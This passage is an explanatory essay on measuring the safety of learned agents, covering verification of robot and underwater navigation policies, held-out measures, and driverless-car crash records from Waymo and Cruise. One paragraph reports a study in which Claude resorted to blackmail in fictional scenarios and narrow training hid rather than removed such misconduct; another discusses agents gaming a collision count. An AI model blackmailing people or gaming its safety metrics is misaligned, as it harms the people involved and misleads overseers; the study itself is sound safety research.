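Single-step properties also leave out what happens between decisions. In *Aquatic Navigation*, Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara (2024) built a simulator in which an underwater vehicle has to find its way through caves. They steered one vehicle safely through a cave without currents, then had a second vehicle repeat the same actions with currents. The second vehicle hit the walls three times, so whether an action is safe there depends on the currents as well as on the network.

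Verifying a whole trip therefore requires a model of how the surroundings respond. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that track, step by step, all the states the robot could reach. To avoid missing any, these methods usually track a slightly larger set than the true one, and the excess grows with each step. Eventually the set may include collisions that could never happen, so the proof fails even if the robot is safe. The survey lists rare events over long trips and uncertainty about the environment as open problems.

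Other methods try to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action and so estimate the size of this unsafe region. On one small benchmark, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds. The region's size doesn't show how often the robot will collide, because a tiny region may correspond to a doorway that the robot uses on every trip, and a large one to sensor readings that hardly ever occur.

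*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns verification into a score. For each state along a robot's path, the researchers computed bounds on the speeds and turns the network might choose if its inputs were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine combinations of speed and turn from within those bounds for one control step. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision. The researchers say this is a robustness test and not a proof that the robot is safe.

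The table compares VIA, the paper's own method, with two others in simulation. Cost is the number of steps that a robot spends within half a metre of an obstacle.

| Method | Episodes with a collision | Average cost | States that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety constraint | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO, limits average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, limits cost in the worst episodes | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

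He and colleagues point out that RCPO has the lowest average cost but VIA has more states that pass, so average cost can hide risk. I agree about cost, but an ordinary collision rate also ranks VIA above RCPO. The new score ranks TD3 above RCPO, although TD3 collided nearly four times as often. With only five training runs per method, neither ranking is certain.

The score has the same weakness as collisions per time step. Most states on a trip are nowhere near an obstacle, so a robot can pass in 99 states out of 100 and crash in the last. When the researchers moved VIA to a physical robot for 500 trials, its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the share of states that passed went from 99.1% to 99.2%. They take the stable score as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins, but it seems at least as good a reason to doubt that the score tracks collisions.

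Corsi and colleagues used a much stricter score when they tested their vehicle in a simulated copy of Porth yr Ogof, a cave in Wales. They counted any run with a collision as a failure. In an earlier test, a penalty for coming close to the walls had reduced collisions but not eliminated them.

### Measures kept out of training

Searches and proofs are most useful as held-out measures, which play no part in training or selecting the agent. If a held-out measure of harm covers what the collision count misses, and both fall together, the agent has probably become safer. A second front bumper on the vacuum would not help, because it would register the same collisions as the first.

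If only the collision count falls, that doesn't prove the agent is gaming it, because the two measures may diverge by chance or because the test conditions have changed. The evidence for gaming is stronger if the divergence recurs in new training runs, is absent in agents trained without the collision penalty, and comes with a visible change in behaviour that doesn't add to the count.

A held-out measure can also reveal improvements that the reward does not reflect. Corsi and colleagues' standard reward gave 500 for reaching the exit and subtracted only 0.01 for a collision, the same as for each time step. Vehicles trained in stages, from an easy cave to harder ones, ended with about the same reward as vehicles trained on the full task from the start, but had fewer collisions, including in unfamiliar caves.

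Selecting agents by a measure makes that measure less reliable for judging them, much as training on it does. Suppose a developer tests 50 policies on 100 episodes each, and every policy has a true collision rate of 4%. Each policy has a 1.7% chance of finishing with no collisions, but there is a 57% chance that at least one of the 50 will. If the developer picks that policy and applies the 3/n rule, the resulting upper bound of 3% will be below the true rate. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes avoids this error. A proved property holds however the developer found the policy, but selection by proof can still favour policies that are worse in ways the property doesn't cover.

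The same applies to failures found by a search. Uesato and colleagues suggest adding them to training, which is a sensible way to fix them. Afterwards, good results on the added tracks are weak evidence about other tracks, so the developer needs to search again.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The company's researchers tested whether Claude would pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, in a fictional situation. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons. But training on situations close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The researchers warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without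 making it much rarer in general. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the test and better results on a broader audit.

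## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough on public roads to provide a crash record worth studying, with real injuries instead of outcomes determined by a simulator. This record is better evidence about whether fewer collisions mean less harm than about reinforcement learning, because developers' papers mostly describe research systems, not the software that carries passengers.

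### How developers train their planners

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published work on both imitation and reinforcement learning. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on about 30 million examples of human driving. Imitation alone wasn't enough, so they added artificial near-disasters to the examples and, without using reinforcement learning, penalised planned paths that hit something or left the road. Waymo said at the time that the planner in its cars combined machine learning with explicit reasoning.

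*Imitation Is Not Enough*, the 2022 study that cut failures in difficult scenes by 38%, also came from Waymo researchers. It used reinforcement learning, but the tests took place in simulation. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) describes a demonstration on a short stretch of road, in which researchers at the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to train a real car to follow a lane. The car's reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over.

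A deployed fleet's crash record reflects the whole system, including learned networks, hand-written rules, maps, remote staff who give the car guidance on request, and the company's choice of streets. It therefore can't show that a collision penalty caused a low crash rate. The same checks still apply, because whether fewer collisions mean less harm doesn't depend on how the driving policy was made.

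### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its crashes using the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It compares that count with the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

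| Outcome | Average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate because they assume that Waymo's crashes are independent random events and that the human rate is known exactly. The second assumption is nearly right because the human rate is based on billions of miles.

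The reduction in crashes has held as the fleet has grown. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) covers neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of nearly 100 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reports a 94% reduction over 220 million miles. Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers. One of them, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

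The human benchmark combines police crash records with estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. For the any-injury outcome, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the police count by 0.68. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and it can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

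Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

A second complication is that some driverless cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators of driverless cars. Among the more severe crashes, 43.8% of those with a passenger in the driverless car caused an injury, compared with 13.8% of those without. The overall figure was 28.1%, so if every car had carried a passenger, there might have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would become about 285, and the reduction would be 72%. After adjusting for the first complication as well, the reduction is still about 59%.

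Waymo responds to the point about empty cars by citing its airbag figures, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Those figures show nearly the same reduction as its injury figures do.

Empty driving also increases exposure to crashes. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. If a private car would have made the same trips without the empty miles, two Waymo miles replace one human mile. At 18% of the human crash rate, that still reduces injury crashes per useful mile by about 64%. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, but this understates its case, because more than five Waymo miles would have to replace each human mile before the reduction in crashes disappeared.

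### Which crashes became rarer

The overall reduction hides large differences between types of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Average drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
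| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Following an earlier crash between others | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the injury crashes expected from average drivers. This might suggest that the cars avoid hitting others by braking abruptly and getting hit from behind. Benchmarks that don't count rear collisions against the agent miss this transfer of risk.

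Jang's results allow a rough check. In the more severe rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.121 times as often as they were struck, whereas the ratio for human drivers was 1. If these ratios hold here, Waymo's cars ran into someone in about 9 of their 88 crashes and were hit in about 79, while the 169 crashes for average drivers split into about 85 of each. Waymo's cars would then have run into others 89% less often than average drivers did, but been hit about as often.

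An empty car has nobody inside to suffer a neck injury, so injury counts could miss a rise in how often others hit it. The airbag counts are a better test here. On the same assumption, others hit Waymo's cars hard enough to set off an airbag about 30 times, compared with 28 or 29 times for cars with average drivers. So there is no sign of a large transfer of risk, though neither count includes drivers who braked hard and just avoided a collision.

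Jang also found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 64.7% of driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 6.3% of human-driven cars. This may reflect caution, or the cars may be stopping where other drivers don't expect them to.

The federal reports can also be misleading. Only the driverless car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle did in 159. These counts don't show that driverless cars suffer more damage, because operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to decide from these descriptions who hit whom, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle.

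### An outside count and insurance claims

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, read operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance variation in the count of 64.

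Phoenix had the largest reduction, at 76%, followed by Los Angeles at 71% and San Francisco at 35%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result.

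Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in San Francisco, which makes the evidence from that city harder to dismiss. The two results cover different years and outcomes, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 66%.

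Insurance claims provide another measure. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. In 3.8 million miles of driving, Waymo's property damage claims were 76% less frequent, and it had no bodily injury claims. A follow-up study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains little of the difference.

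| Measure | Reduction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 82% | Empty cars, and an estimate of unreported human crashes |
| Airbag deployments (Waymo) | 82% | Misses many injuries to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 68% | Relies on judgements about operators' own descriptions |
| Bodily injury claims (Swiss Re) | 92% | Covers liability, not all harm, and some claims arrive late |

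Agreement between these four measures is stronger evidence than four repetitions of one of them, because they have different weaknesses. Empty cars could lower the injury figure, but they wouldn't stop airbags from deploying. Overestimating unreported crashes could raise the injury benchmark, but the IIHS count and the insurance claims don't use that estimate. Liability claims could miss crashes that Waymo provoked without being liable, but the other three measures include crashes regardless of fault. None of these weaknesses alone could produce all four reductions, so a real improvement is by far the simplest explanation.

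The four measures share some weaknesses that their agreement can't correct. They all depend on mileage figures from Waymo and describe driving in places that Waymo chose. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results don't show how the same software would perform in heavy snow, or how other companies' cars perform. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other operator because none of the others publishes its driverless mileage.

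### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a defect could cause the cars to pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping for it.

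Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the dates from the regulator's filing. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

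A crash rate doesn't include these violations. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix...* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but a lack of collisions shows little about the danger to a child. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Even if none of these 25 ended in a collision, the 3/n reasoning used for clean test records would rule out only a collision risk above about 11% per violation.

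However, the regulator's statement doesn't prove that the update failed. Nobody has published how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update. If the fleet drove many more miles near schools afterwards, the share of encounters that ended in a violation could have fallen while the number of violations rose. More bus cameras or closer attention from schools would also increase the number of reports.

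Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Citations are also a proxy, since a violation leads to one only if someone records it and the police act on it. The period also includes the summer holidays. As of mid-November 2026, NHTSA had made no finding about the update. To settle the question, NHTSA needs the number of violations per school bus encounter for each software version.

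### Cruise and what followed the first impact

In April 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, reported that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. A single crash six months later eventually led to the end of its robotaxi service.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed for that case, made the car pull over instead of staying put. The car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. Investigators hired by Cruise published this account in January 2024.

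A collision count records this as one event, just as it would have if the car had stayed where it first stopped. A severity measure based on the car's own change in speed would also mostly miss the difference, because dragging a person barely changes a car's speed. Waymo's method of recording the worst injury in the whole sequence would show how badly she was hurt, but not that much of the harm came from a separate decision after the collision. A penalty per collision trains an agent to avoid collisions, but not to respond well after one.

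The crash also exposed a weakness in the records, because Cruise's early reports to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also admitted submitting a false report in a deferred prosecution agreement, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars. Most public research on driverless crashes relies on operators' reports, so the case is a good reason to value insurance claims and police records, which people outside the company start.

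### How many miles a fatality rate needs

Deaths are the most important harm to measure, and the hardest. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is below the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule for clean test records applies here, with miles in place of episodes. At 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

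Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the required distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person was killed. If that death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with a second death it rises to about 578 million.

A driverless fleet's record includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, though whether all of these deaths should count is debatable. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo warns about the same mismatch for crashes in general, since an average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A fair benchmark would count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the streets where the fleet drives.

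A clean record over 275 million miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that they are 20% better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's cars have driven about 2.5% of that.

A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If driverless cars really have 80% fewer deaths per mile, 600 million miles would produce an average of 1.3 deaths instead of 6.5. A count of two or fewer would be significant at the 5% level, and would occur about 86% of the time. A reduction in serious injuries is even easier to detect, because Waymo's benchmark for them is about 20 times the national death rate. Waymo can therefore report a clear reduction in serious injuries, but says it doesn't yet have enough miles to do the same for deaths alone.

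These calculations treat all the miles as driven by one unchanging driver. Waymo combines the data from all its software versions, so a new version that was worse in some rare situation could raise the average crash rate very little before anyone noticed the problem. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test driving to establish safety.

### Whether the average should decide

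Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a lower average crash rate is necessary for safety but not sufficient. One of his reasons is that the average can fall while risk moves from one group to another, for example from passengers to pedestrians. Another reason is that society expects each driver to take reasonable care. A person who drives past a stopped school bus can't excuse it by pointing to years without a crash, and Koopman sees no reason to give a company's software that excuse. He also wants companies to fix known patterns of dangerous behaviour before they cause a death, even if the average crash rate is low.

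On the first point, Waymo's record is reassuring so far, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. The school bus violations clearly illustrate the other two points.

The opposing view is that lives saved should count most. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, Kalra and Groves compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than average drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures the study modelled. Slotkin uses Waymo's data to make a similar case, which eWeek describes as presenting the cars as a public health breakthrough. By Waymo's figures, average drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so suspending the fleet over a rare fault would also lead to injuries if people drove the same distance themselves.

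This is a strong argument against withdrawing the cars, but a much weaker one against holding them to further standards. Waymo can correct how its cars behave near school buses, as a recall requires, without giving up their low crash rate at intersections. The two sides conflict only when a fault is serious enough to justify stopping the fleet until the company has fixed it. Even then, someone who cares only about the number of lives saved has to consider that one terrible crash can stop a programme from preventing any more injuries, as happened to Cruise after 2023.

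Waymo does not treat its crash statistics as sufficient evidence of safety either. It says they measure the effect of its cars after deployment, and that a separate safety case must support any claim that a new version is "safe enough". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable.
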